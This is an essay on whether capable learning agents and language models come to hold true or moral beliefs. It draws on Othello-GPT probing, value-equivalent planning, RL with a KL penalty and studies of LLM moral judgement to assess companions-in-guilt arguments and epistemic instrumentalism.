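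An early experiment showed that a model can learn about the situation a text describes by learning to predict the text. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it a board or the rules. After training on millions of randomly generated games, it predicted an illegal move about once in 10,000 predictions. The researchers then trained a second, much smaller network, called a probe, to work out the contents of each square from the first model's internal activity. The probe was wrong about 1.7 per cent of the time. When the researchers changed that activity to represent a different board, the model predicted moves that were legal on the new board. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) later found that a simpler probe was enough if it classified pieces as "mine" or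 "yours" instead of "black" or "white".

Othello-GPT was trained on random games, so its training did not reward winning. In an online discussion, one commenter predicted that reinforcement learning to play perfectly would make such a model discard facts about the board that are irrelevant to winning. If a variant of the game let a player win by pressing a button on the first move, the best agent would need no other information about Othello. This prediction applies the theory of value equivalence to a model that already represents more than it needs. Another commenter replied that developers stop training long before a model performs perfectly. The first agreed that a large language model controlling a robot would probably keep most of its knowledge, but expected a smaller, specialised copy to lose more. A direct test would train Othello-GPT to win and then use probes to see which facts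 about the board remain.

Even without reinforcement learning, a model can predict well without learning the laws that produced its data. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a model on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions very accurately. The researchers then trained it a little further to predict the forces on the planets, to test whether it would use Newton's law of gravitation, which had generated all the paths. The forces it predicted instead fitted a strange formula that changed with the sample of solar systems.

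Vafa and colleagues also tested models trained on Othello, which tended to treat two boards alike if both allowed the same next moves, even when the pieces were in different places. This is compatible with the earlier result, because a probe shows that information about the board is present somewhere in the model, while Vafa and colleagues tested what a model relies on when it learns something new. But it means that training on prediction can also allow false or incomplete models, since the model has to preserve only what matters for the next prediction. A value-equivalent model is similar, except that what it has to preserve is whatever affects value.

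The planetary model learned only from the paths of planets. Language models trained on physicists' writings can state Newton's law because people discovered it and wrote it down. Whether a language model can learn moral truths this way depends on whether people have discovered them.

Suppose 70 per cent of writers who discuss a certain act call it acceptable and 30 per cent call it wrong, and nothing in the context shows which a given writer will say. A model has three obvious options.

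| Probability the model gives to "acceptable" | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.61 |
| 0.99 | 1.39 |
| 0.01 | 3.23 |

The best prediction is 0.7, whether the act is acceptable or wrong. If the act is wrong, a model that based its prediction on that fact would have by far the highest loss. The same reasoning applies to arithmetic, but there the truth improves predictions much more. Most people who write "37 × 46 =" go on to write 1702, because they have calculated it or used a machine that did. A model that can multiply will therefore predict their answers well, even for multiplications it has never seen.

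If people can work out moral truths the way they work out sums, a model might predict moral writing better by reasoning the same way. It might also reason better than most writers, by combining their arguments so that individual mistakes cancel out. So text prediction can pass on moral knowledge that people already have, but it can't show that people have any. It also teaches the model many incompatible views. A model can learn to predict what Kant and Bentham would each say next without agreeing with either.

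### What later training preserves

After learning to predict text, a language model usually trains on rewards, such as people's ratings of its answers or the result of checking a calculation. One might expect this to erase whatever doesn't affect the reward. But a common method subtracts a penalty for moving away from the original model, so that the agent maximises

average reward − β × KL(new model, original model)

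where KL again measures the difference between two sets of probabilities, and β sets the size of the penalty. The best new probability of each answer is proportional to

(its original probability) × e^(reward / β)

Suppose the original model gives three answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The first two earn a reward of 1, the third earns 0, and β is 1. The new probabilities are about 0.57, 0.34 and 0.08. The third answer becomes less likely, but the first two keep their 5 to 3 ratio. When answers earn the same reward, this method preserves the model's original preferences between them. It can therefore preserve truths that don't affect the reward, as well as harmless errors, which the value-equivalence losses described earlier left uncorrected for a similar reason.

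Two studies from 2025 suggest that reinforcement learning preserves much of what a model could already do but can also narrow what it does. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal compared it with supervised training, in which a model imitates correct answers. When both methods brought models to the same level on a new task, those trained by reinforcement learning had forgotten less of what they could do before. How much a model forgot depended closely on how far its answers to the new task had moved from the original model's.

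In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues gave models many attempts at each problem. The models trained by reinforcement learning solved more problems when allowed one attempt, but the original models solved more when allowed many. Training had made good answers more frequent and some rarer solutions harder to reach. In *ProRL*, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that longer training on more varied tasks could produce solutions that the original model never reached, so training doesn't always narrow the range of solutions a model can find.

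These experiments measure what models can do on tasks such as mathematics and programming. They don't show whether a belief that has no effect on reward persists in a model. Moral beliefs are a more complicated case because developers often do reward moral answers, so they can deliberately change these beliefs in later training.

### Moral judgement in language models

The simplest way to test a language model's moral judgements is to compare them with people's. Dillion, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI Language Models Replace Human Participants?*, had GPT-3.5 rate 464 short scenarios that people had already rated for how ethical the behaviour was. The correlation between the model's ratings and the average human ratings was 0.95, out of a maximum of 1. We should expect a high correlation from a system trained to predict what people write.

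Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) then tested whether people would value a model's advice. They showed 900 Americans the columnist's and GPT-4o's answers to 50 dilemmas from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* advice column. On average, participants rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. But advice can seem better because it is clearer or more tactful, and participants could rate its correctness only by their own moral opinions.

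Agreement can also hide inconsistency. *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared several models with a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models tended more strongly than people to prefer doing nothing over taking an action with the same result. Most of them also tended to answer "no", so they gave opposite advice when the researchers reworded the question. If a model says "no" both when asked whether to report a colleague and when asked whether to stay silent, at least one answer must be bad advice. The researchers traced these biases at least partly to the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot.

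Inconsistency of this kind is evidence of error that doesn't depend on any particular moral theory, but its absence isn't evidence that a model's moral beliefs are true, as Chappell's aliens illustrate. A model that always counted pain as good could give consistent answers however the questions were reworded.

*MoReBench* (Chiu et al., 2025) comes closer to testing the by-product argument. It contains 1,000 moral scenarios and more than 23,000 criteria that experts would use to judge a model's reasoning about them, such as whether the model notices an important consideration or gives harmful advice. A model's performance in mathematics, programming and science did not predict how well it reasoned by these criteria, and larger models were not reliably better. If moral ability came automatically with general ability, one would expect a clearer connection. But the criteria reflect what experts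 consider good moral reasoning, and later models may show a different pattern.

All of these studies use human judgement as their standard, except where they test only for consistency. A model trained on the writings of a society that accepted slavery could match that society's opinions almost perfectly, and readers there might have rated its advice highly. One could instead train a model only on old texts and check whether, after long reflection, it reached moral views that people adopted later. Success would show that the model could predict where human opinion was heading, but we could count this as evidence of moral knowledge only if we also assumed that opinion had moved towards the truth.

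## Whether accurate reasoning shows that epistemic reasons are categorical

A capable agent mostly believes what its evidence supports. People who do this usually think they have a reason to, and that they would still have it if their goals were different. If they are right, there are categorical reasons, meaning reasons that apply to an agent whatever its goals. This would help moral realists, because a common objection to moral facts is that they would have to supply categorical reasons. So good reasoning by an agent that never forms a moral belief might still support moral realism. It would support only the condition in step 3 of the convergence argument, that there are moral facts to know, and would leave open whether capable agents know them.

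### The companions-in-guilt argument

Moral error theorists hold that there are no moral facts, so every judgement that claims to describe one is false. One of their arguments is that moral facts would give people reasons regardless of what they wanted, and that nothing could do that. In *The Normative Web*, Cuneo (2007) replies with a companions-in-guilt argument, which defends moral facts by finding other facts that look equally suspicious but we can't do without. His companions are epistemic facts, such as the fact that a belief is justified or irrational. The book's review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* sets out the argument in five steps.

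1. Without moral facts, there would be no epistemic facts either.
2. There are epistemic facts.
3. So there are moral facts.
4. If there are moral facts, moral realism is true.
5. So moral realism is true.

Cuneo defends step 1 by going through the usual objections to moral facts, which are that they apply to people regardless of their desires, don't seem to explain other facts, fit badly into a scientific picture of the world, and attract endless disagreement. He argues that epistemic facts share all these features. For example, it is irrational to believe that the moon landing was faked, even for someone who wants that to be true. Disagreement is a harder case, since people seem to disagree less about evidence than about morals. Cuneo replies that the two subjects are too closely connected for that to be likely, and he points to deep disputes over whether religious beliefs are credible.

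He supports step 2 by arguing that if there were no epistemic facts, nobody would have a reason to believe anything, including that there are no epistemic facts. This doesn't quite prove step 2, because the view that there are no epistemic facts could be true even if nobody had a reason to believe it, but it does put anyone who argues for that view in an awkward position. He defends step 4 only briefly in the book, and a constructivist, who thinks that moral truth depends on people's attitudes, would reject it.

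Cowie (*Why Companions in Guilt Arguments Won't Work*, 2014) grants for the sake of argument that moral and epistemic facts share the suspicious features and that epistemic facts exist. He still thinks the argument fails, because the usual grounds for believing in epistemic facts don't carry over to moral ones. Denying all reasons for belief may be self-defeating, but denying moral reasons isn't, since there could still be excellent reasons to believe that morality is an illusion. Similarly, a shopkeeper who distrusts banknotes with blurred printing might confirm from its serial number that one of them is genuine. She would learn that blurred printing doesn't prove forgery, but she could still suspect her other blurred notes. Cowie seems right about this, although his objection means the error theorist can no longer argue simply that no categorical reasons exist.

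Other defences of epistemic facts do carry over to morality. For example, one might argue that there must be epistemic facts because some beliefs are obviously better justified than others. In the same way, one can argue that there must be moral facts because torturing babies for fun is obviously wrong. Cowie answers that anyone who accepts this argument about torture can use it directly against the error theorist, without the comparison with belief.

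Campbell (2017), in *Companions in Guilt Arguments and Moore's Paradox*, defends the comparison. He thinks one can't coherently deny that there are categorical reasons for belief, and he compares the denial to saying "It's raining, but I don't believe it". It does sound odd to say "The evidence shows that it's raining, but that gives me no reason to believe it". But that may be because anyone who sincerely says the evidence shows it's raining normally already believes it is. This would explain why the sentence is hard to assert, but it wouldn't show that the reason is independent of the speaker's goals.

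### Reasons that depend on goals

Epistemic instrumentalists can also resist step 1, because they deny that reasons for belief are categorical and hold that they depend on the believer's goals. *Evidential Support and Instrumental Rationality* (Brössel, Eder and Huber 2013) traces a view of this kind to the philosopher W. V. Quine, who described the study of good belief as a branch of engineering, "the technology of truth-seeking". An engineer who wants a bridge to stay up has a reason to calculate the loads on it, and the instrumentalist thinks reasons for belief work the same way.

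Hilary Kornblith gives the example of someone choosing between two toasters. She has to work out what would follow from buying each one, decide how much she values those results, and do some arithmetic. Whether she cares about the price or the toast, she will choose better if her way of forming beliefs leads her to the truth at every stage. Kornblith concludes that everyone has a reason to form beliefs that way, but that the reason still comes from what each person wants.

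In *Two Types of Epistemic Instrumentalism*, Côté-Bouchard distinguishes two claims that instrumentalists often conflate. The first is that epistemic norms require people to pursue epistemic goals, such as having true beliefs. The second is that people have a reason to follow those norms because doing so serves their goals, of whatever kind. Neither claim implies the other. For example, someone might think that moral rules are God's commands, but that we have a reason to obey them because obedience helps people flourish. Similarly, an instrumentalist can hold that epistemic norms require people to follow the evidence and don't mention goals, but that people have a reason to comply only when doing so serves their goals.

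### Matters nobody cares about

The best-known objection to instrumentalism, from Thomas Kelly's 2003 paper *Epistemic Rationality as Instrumental Rationality*, is that it seems to give people too few reasons for belief. Kelly has no goal that depends on whether Bertrand Russell was left-handed, but if he came across good evidence that Russell was, he would seem to have a reason to believe it. Sometimes a person even prefers not to know. In a case by Côté-Bouchard that *Against Universal Epistemic Instrumentalism* repeats, Max has missed the last episode of his favourite television series and overhears that the hero dies. The belief will spoil his evening, but it would be irrational for him to go on thinking that the hero survives.

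Sharadin (2016), in *Epistemic instrumentalism and the reason to believe in accord with the evidence*, presents the problem as three claims that can't all be true:

- Everyone has a reason to believe what their evidence supports.
- That reason depends on people's goals.
- No reason that depends on people's goals applies to everyone.

Some instrumentalists deny the last claim because they think everyone wants to believe the truth. But their reply works only if people want the truth about everything, and Kelly reports that he doesn't care whether Russell was left-handed. Insisting that he must care, because otherwise the reason wouldn't apply to everyone, assumes what the instrumentalist was supposed to explain.

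Others think that true beliefs are always useful, whatever a person wants. Mark Schroeder has considered a version of this idea in which a seemingly harmless false belief makes other false beliefs more likely, and those lead to still others, until one of them affects something the person cares about. Sharadin finds it incredible that this always happens. Suppose he wakes up convinced, without evidence, that it rained in Paris on Napoleon's 22nd birthday. If he wants a coffee, he needs to be right about money, filters and which shops are open, and his belief about Paris makes no difference to any of those.

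The theory of value equivalence gives a stricter example. If an agent's model of the earlier gamble represents the irrelevant lamp as always green, when it is actually red or green at random, the agent loses nothing, however long it plans. This refutes the general claim that a false belief must eventually harm its holder. A person's beliefs are more interconnected than the entries in such a model, though, so a mistake about Paris might one day combine with something else to cause harm.

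Sharadin's own solution is to give up the first of the three claims. Reasons to follow the evidence are extremely widespread, but they don't apply to everyone about everything. We think they do because we almost never meet an exception, and it is hard to be sure when we have, since a fact that seems useless may matter later. Sharadin adds Sinan Dogramaci's point that we assess one another's beliefs partly so that we can rely on them. For that purpose, calling a belief rational has to mean that it would be rational for anyone with the same evidence, whatever they want.

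This explains the intuition behind Kelly's objection without any categorical reasons, although the instrumentalist still has to accept that Max may have no reason to believe what he heard. Côté-Bouchard's distinction makes this easier to accept. If the norms of belief don't mention goals, Max breaks one by thinking that the hero survives, and we can call him irrational for it even though he has no reason to care on this occasion. Sharadin takes a similar position in *Epistemic Instrumentalism Explained*. He rejects the view that epistemic requirements vary with what is good for the believer, but still uses instrumentalism to explain why it matters whether people meet them.

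In a later book, *Morality and Epistemic Judgement*, Cowie compares reasons for belief to the reasons that come from law, etiquette and the rules of games. If a student asks why he should follow epistemic norms, Cowie thinks the obvious answer is that it will be good for him, but that this would be a strange answer if the student asked why he should be moral. Cuneo and Case reply in a review that they would also tell the student about the value of understanding and the badness of superstition. They imagine people like the passengers in the film *Wall-E*, whom machines look after so well that they never need to think clearly to get what they want. Cuneo and Case believe these people would still have a reason to avoid ignorance.

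They also argue that Cowie can't use his view to defend the moral error theory. On his account, people have a reason to follow epistemic norms only because of how those norms bear on their own good. If facts about a person's good give that person genuine reasons regardless of what they want, those facts look as suspicious as moral facts. If they give reasons only to people with certain desires, one could say the same about moral reasons, and moral judgements might then be true. This is a serious problem for someone who wants to reject moral facts and keep epistemic ones, but an instrumentalist who thinks that moral reasons also depend on goals can accept the argument.

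### Why an agent is accurate, and what it has reason to believe

To judge whether a planning agent's accuracy bears on this dispute, we have to separate three questions: why the agent is accurate, whether it has any reasons for belief, and whether those reasons would apply to it whatever its goals were.

Training an agent on value corrects only the errors that affect its estimates of reward and value, so the false prediction of ending B can persist until the payoffs change. The agent's accuracy therefore depends on the payoffs, and we can explain it without mentioning any reason that holds regardless of them. If the agent were responding to categorical reasons for belief, it would be strange for it to correct only the errors that affect those estimates.

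Even a complete explanation of how an agent came to be accurate doesn't tell us whether it has reasons, because the cause of a belief can differ from the reasons for it. A man who checks the gas every night out of nervous habit still has a good reason to check it. A thermometer is accurate because someone built it well, but it has no reason to show one temperature rather than another.

We also can't infer from the cause of the agent's accuracy that any reasons it has depend on its goals. Realists don't claim that everyone responds to categorical reasons. They think Shakespeare's Iago had a reason not to ruin Othello, although he wasn't moved by it. Similarly, they can say that the agent has a reason to correct its model of the lamp, but that its training made it insensitive to that reason. So the errors of value-equivalent agents don't refute categorical reasons, and their accuracy isn't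 evidence for such reasons either, since the usefulness of accurate models explains it equally well.

*In defence of instrumentalism about epistemic normativity* (Cowie, 2014) offers a positive argument for instrumentalism based on usefulness. It is useful to believe what the evidence supports, and we also have a reason to believe it. Cowie argues that anyone who rejects instrumentalism has to accept this as an embarrassing coincidence, because on their view the usefulness isn't the source of the reason.

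A realist could answer that evidence gives us a reason to believe something because it indicates what is true, and that true beliefs tend to be useful. That would remove much of the coincidence, provided one already accepts that signs of truth give people reasons regardless of what they want. Value-equivalent agents also make the coincidence smaller, since they can get what they want without always following the evidence. But agents with many goals can do this much less, because they need to be accurate about far more, so Cowie's argument keeps some force for them.

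### An agent with no view and an agent with a false one

Few realists think that we must believe every truth for which we have evidence. Someone who knows that a box holds 144 eggs could also form the beliefs that it holds more than 143, more than 142 and so on, but does nothing wrong by stopping. A more plausible norm is that any view you do have should fit your evidence. An agent whose model leaves out the lamp has no view about its colour, so it doesn't breach this norm, even though the colour is plain to see.

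Cuneo and Case go further and deny that strong evidence for a trivial truth is enough to give anyone a genuine reason to believe it. In their view, a person has such a reason if the belief would contribute to something like understanding or wisdom, or if lacking it would make the person ignorant or bull-headed. Neither is typically the case for trivial truths. This view protects them from Cowie's argument that there is strong evidence for countless trivial truths which we have no genuine reason to believe. But it weakens Kelly's objection, because they, like Sharadin, would say that someone who doesn't care about Russell's hands typically has no reason to believe that he was left-handed. They disagree with Sharadin about why, since they think the value of understanding doesn't depend on what the person wants.

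The agent is easier to criticise if it represents the lamp falsely. Suppose it has played the gamble 100 times and the lamp was red in 52 of them, but it still represents the lamp as always green. Even if it was 99 per cent sure of this before it started, seeing one red lamp should have reduced that probability to zero. If it had played only three times and seen a green lamp each time, the same view would have been false but easier to excuse. After 100 rounds the agent looks mistaken, and it would look just as mistaken if it had different goals.

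Some realists will say that the agent therefore has a reason to change its mind. Hofmann (2023) argues in *In Defense of Evidential Minimalism* that genuine epistemic normativity requires no further substantive condition. If that is right, the agent's goals don't affect whether it has this reason. Cuneo and Case might say that the agent is being bull-headed.

However, the fact that someone is mistaken whatever their goals are doesn't show that they have a reason to correct the mistake whatever their goals are. A woman who moves a bishop straight ahead breaks a rule of chess whether or not she cares about the game, but she may have no reason to take the move back if she is only trying to keep a small child amused. David Papineau, whom the survey *Companions in Guilt Arguments in Metaethics* quotes, makes the same point about epistemic evaluations. He holds that they identify what would be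 best by a certain standard, as when the best move is to move your queen, but carry no authority of their own. A thermometer that shows 30 degrees in a 20-degree room is also wrong whatever anyone wants, though it has no reasons at all.

The realist can reply that people can stop playing chess but can't stop having beliefs. A chess player who is told she should castle to avoid checkmate can answer that she would be glad to lose. As Sharadin points out, we don't accept a similar excuse from people who ignore evidence. This difference is real, but it may show only that nobody can avoid being judged by standards of evidence. If we were all forced to play chess from birth, the rules would apply to everyone, but we could still ask whether we had a reason to follow them when nothing depended on it.

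The reviewer of Cuneo's book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews imagines an accurate guide to catching fish. Some intelligent cows admire the research, but they eat grass, so it gives them no reason to do anything. When intelligent seals find the guide, its facts do give them reasons to act. The reviewer thinks that facts about evidence matter to people in a similar way, because we all have an interest in getting things right. An agent trained only on value is like the cows when it comes to the lamp. Anyone can see that the agent's evidence counts against "always green", but the agent has no interest that would make that fact a reason for it.

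One could also define a reason for belief as whatever makes the belief more probable. The survey describes an argument of this kind by Chris Heathwood. He thinks that once we know one thing is evidence for another, we can't sensibly ask whether it is also an epistemic reason to believe it, whereas we can always sensibly ask whether an act that causes pleasure is good. On this definition, the agent does have reasons for beliefs about the lamp whatever its goals are, since a red lamp rules out "always green" for everyone. But these reasons would be facts about probability, without the kind of authority that made moral reasons look suspicious, so they would be poor companions for moral reasons.

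According to the survey, the definition probably can't avoid norms altogether. If a claim is 70 per cent likely, for example, someone still has to decide whether that is likely enough to believe it, and a natural answer is that it is enough if believing the claim would be permissible. This problem doesn't arise for the claim about the lamp, because the agent's own observations have ruled that claim out.

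To show that the agent has a categorical reason to correct its mistake, the realist needs something that counts in favour of correcting it even though the agent will never benefit. Cuneo and Case try to supply this with their intuition about the passengers in *Wall-E*. The intuition seems considerably weaker when applied to a program that plays one gamble for ever. That may be because we think understanding is part of a good human life, and don't think a gambling program has a life that could go well or badly. If so, the intuition supports a reason that comes from human good, but doesn't show that evidence gives reasons to every agent that has it.

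### Whether a hidden state is a belief

So far we have assumed that the agent believes what its model contains. This is less clear for MuZero, which plans with hidden states that need not match anything in the environment. If those hidden states aren't beliefs, epistemic norms don't apply to them, so MuZero can't violate those norms by planning with them.

Functionalists identify a belief by what produces it and what it does. The review of Cuneo's book uses a rough version of this test, on which a state is a good candidate for a belief if it responds to how things are and guides behaviour as beliefs do. MuZero's hidden states partly meet both conditions, since they change with the agent's observations and affect which move it makes. But a belief also has content that can be true or false. When MuZero uses one hidden state with a value of 12 for a knife that may be sharp or blunt, it is not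 obvious what that state represents about the knife, and the state is more like an intermediate result in a calculation than a belief.

MuZero's predictions of reward and value are better candidates for beliefs. The prediction that a move will bring a reward of 16 is about the world, experience can show that it is wrong, and the agent uses it to choose moves. So we can reasonably say that MuZero has something close to beliefs about how much reward its actions will bring. The tests of trained models showed that many of these are wrong for actions it seldom takes.

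Agents that learn to reconstruct their observations may have beliefs about more than reward. Such an agent predicts what a lamp will look like, and can be wrong, even if the prediction guides no action because its rewards don't depend on the lamp. Most people's beliefs about the weather on Napoleon's birthday don't guide action either, but we still call them beliefs because people would act on them if something came to depend on the weather, such as a bet. So whether the agent's prediction is a belief depends on whether the agent would use it in the same way if its rewards came to depend on the lamp. We can test this by changing the rewards and seeing whether the agent uses what its model already contains or has to learn about the lamp again.

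Some philosophers think that a state is a belief only if a norm of truth governs it. The reviewer considers a moderate version, on which a few of a person's beliefs can come from wishful thinking, but such states wouldn't count as beliefs if most of the person's supposed beliefs came from it. Training a model only on value doesn't aim at truth. On this view, a purely value-equivalent model might not contain any beliefs, and the agent whose model represents the lamp as always green wouldn't have violated any norm of belief.

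That would let the realist keep categorical reasons for belief, because they would apply only to believers. But it would weaken the convergence claim, because if a planning agent can be very capable without having beliefs, capability doesn't guarantee true beliefs. The reviewer prefers to say that a state which guides behaviour just as beliefs do is a belief, however it arose. A value-equivalent agent can then have false beliefs that don't reduce its performance, so the convergence claim still fails.

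### Why behaviour seldom decides the matter

A capable agent might follow the evidence because of categorical reasons or only because accuracy serves its goals. If it has many goals, the two explanations predict almost the same behaviour. Suppose it has evidence on 1,000 matters, and accuracy is useful for 990 of them. An agent moved by categorical reasons follows the evidence on all 1,000, while one moved only by usefulness follows it on 990. If we pick a matter at random and see that the agent follows the evidence, that observation is about 1.01 times (1 ÷ 0.99) as likely on the first explanation as on the second. After 50 such observations, the ratio is still only about 1.7.

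The agent's behavior on the remaining 10 matters may not show whether it treats epistemic reasons as categorical either. To ignore the evidence on only those matters, the agent must first identify them. If deciding whether a matter is worth getting right takes 0.1 units of effort, checking all 1,000 takes 100 units. If learning about a matter takes 1 unit, learning about all 10 useless ones takes 10. The agent therefore does better to follow the evidence about everything, and it will then behave exactly like an agent that thinks it has a categorical reason to do so.

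A better test would be whether an agent gives up reward to correct its model of the lamp when it knows that nothing will ever depend on the colour. If it did, its ordinary goals wouldn't explain why, but it might want true beliefs for their own sake, as many people do. An instrumentalist would then say that the agent has a reason to correct the model because truth is one of its goals. Watching the agent longer won't show whether it wants the truth or recognises a reason to seek it that would hold even without that desire.

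If an agent can talk and says that everyone has a reason to follow the evidence, its statement is very little evidence that they do. A language model that says this has learned from many people who wrote the same thing. Even if it were sincere, and the belief led it to correct its mistakes, we would learn only what it believes about reasons. Similarly, if a person returns a lost wallet because she thinks God commands it, her action is good evidence of her faith but very little evidence that God exists.
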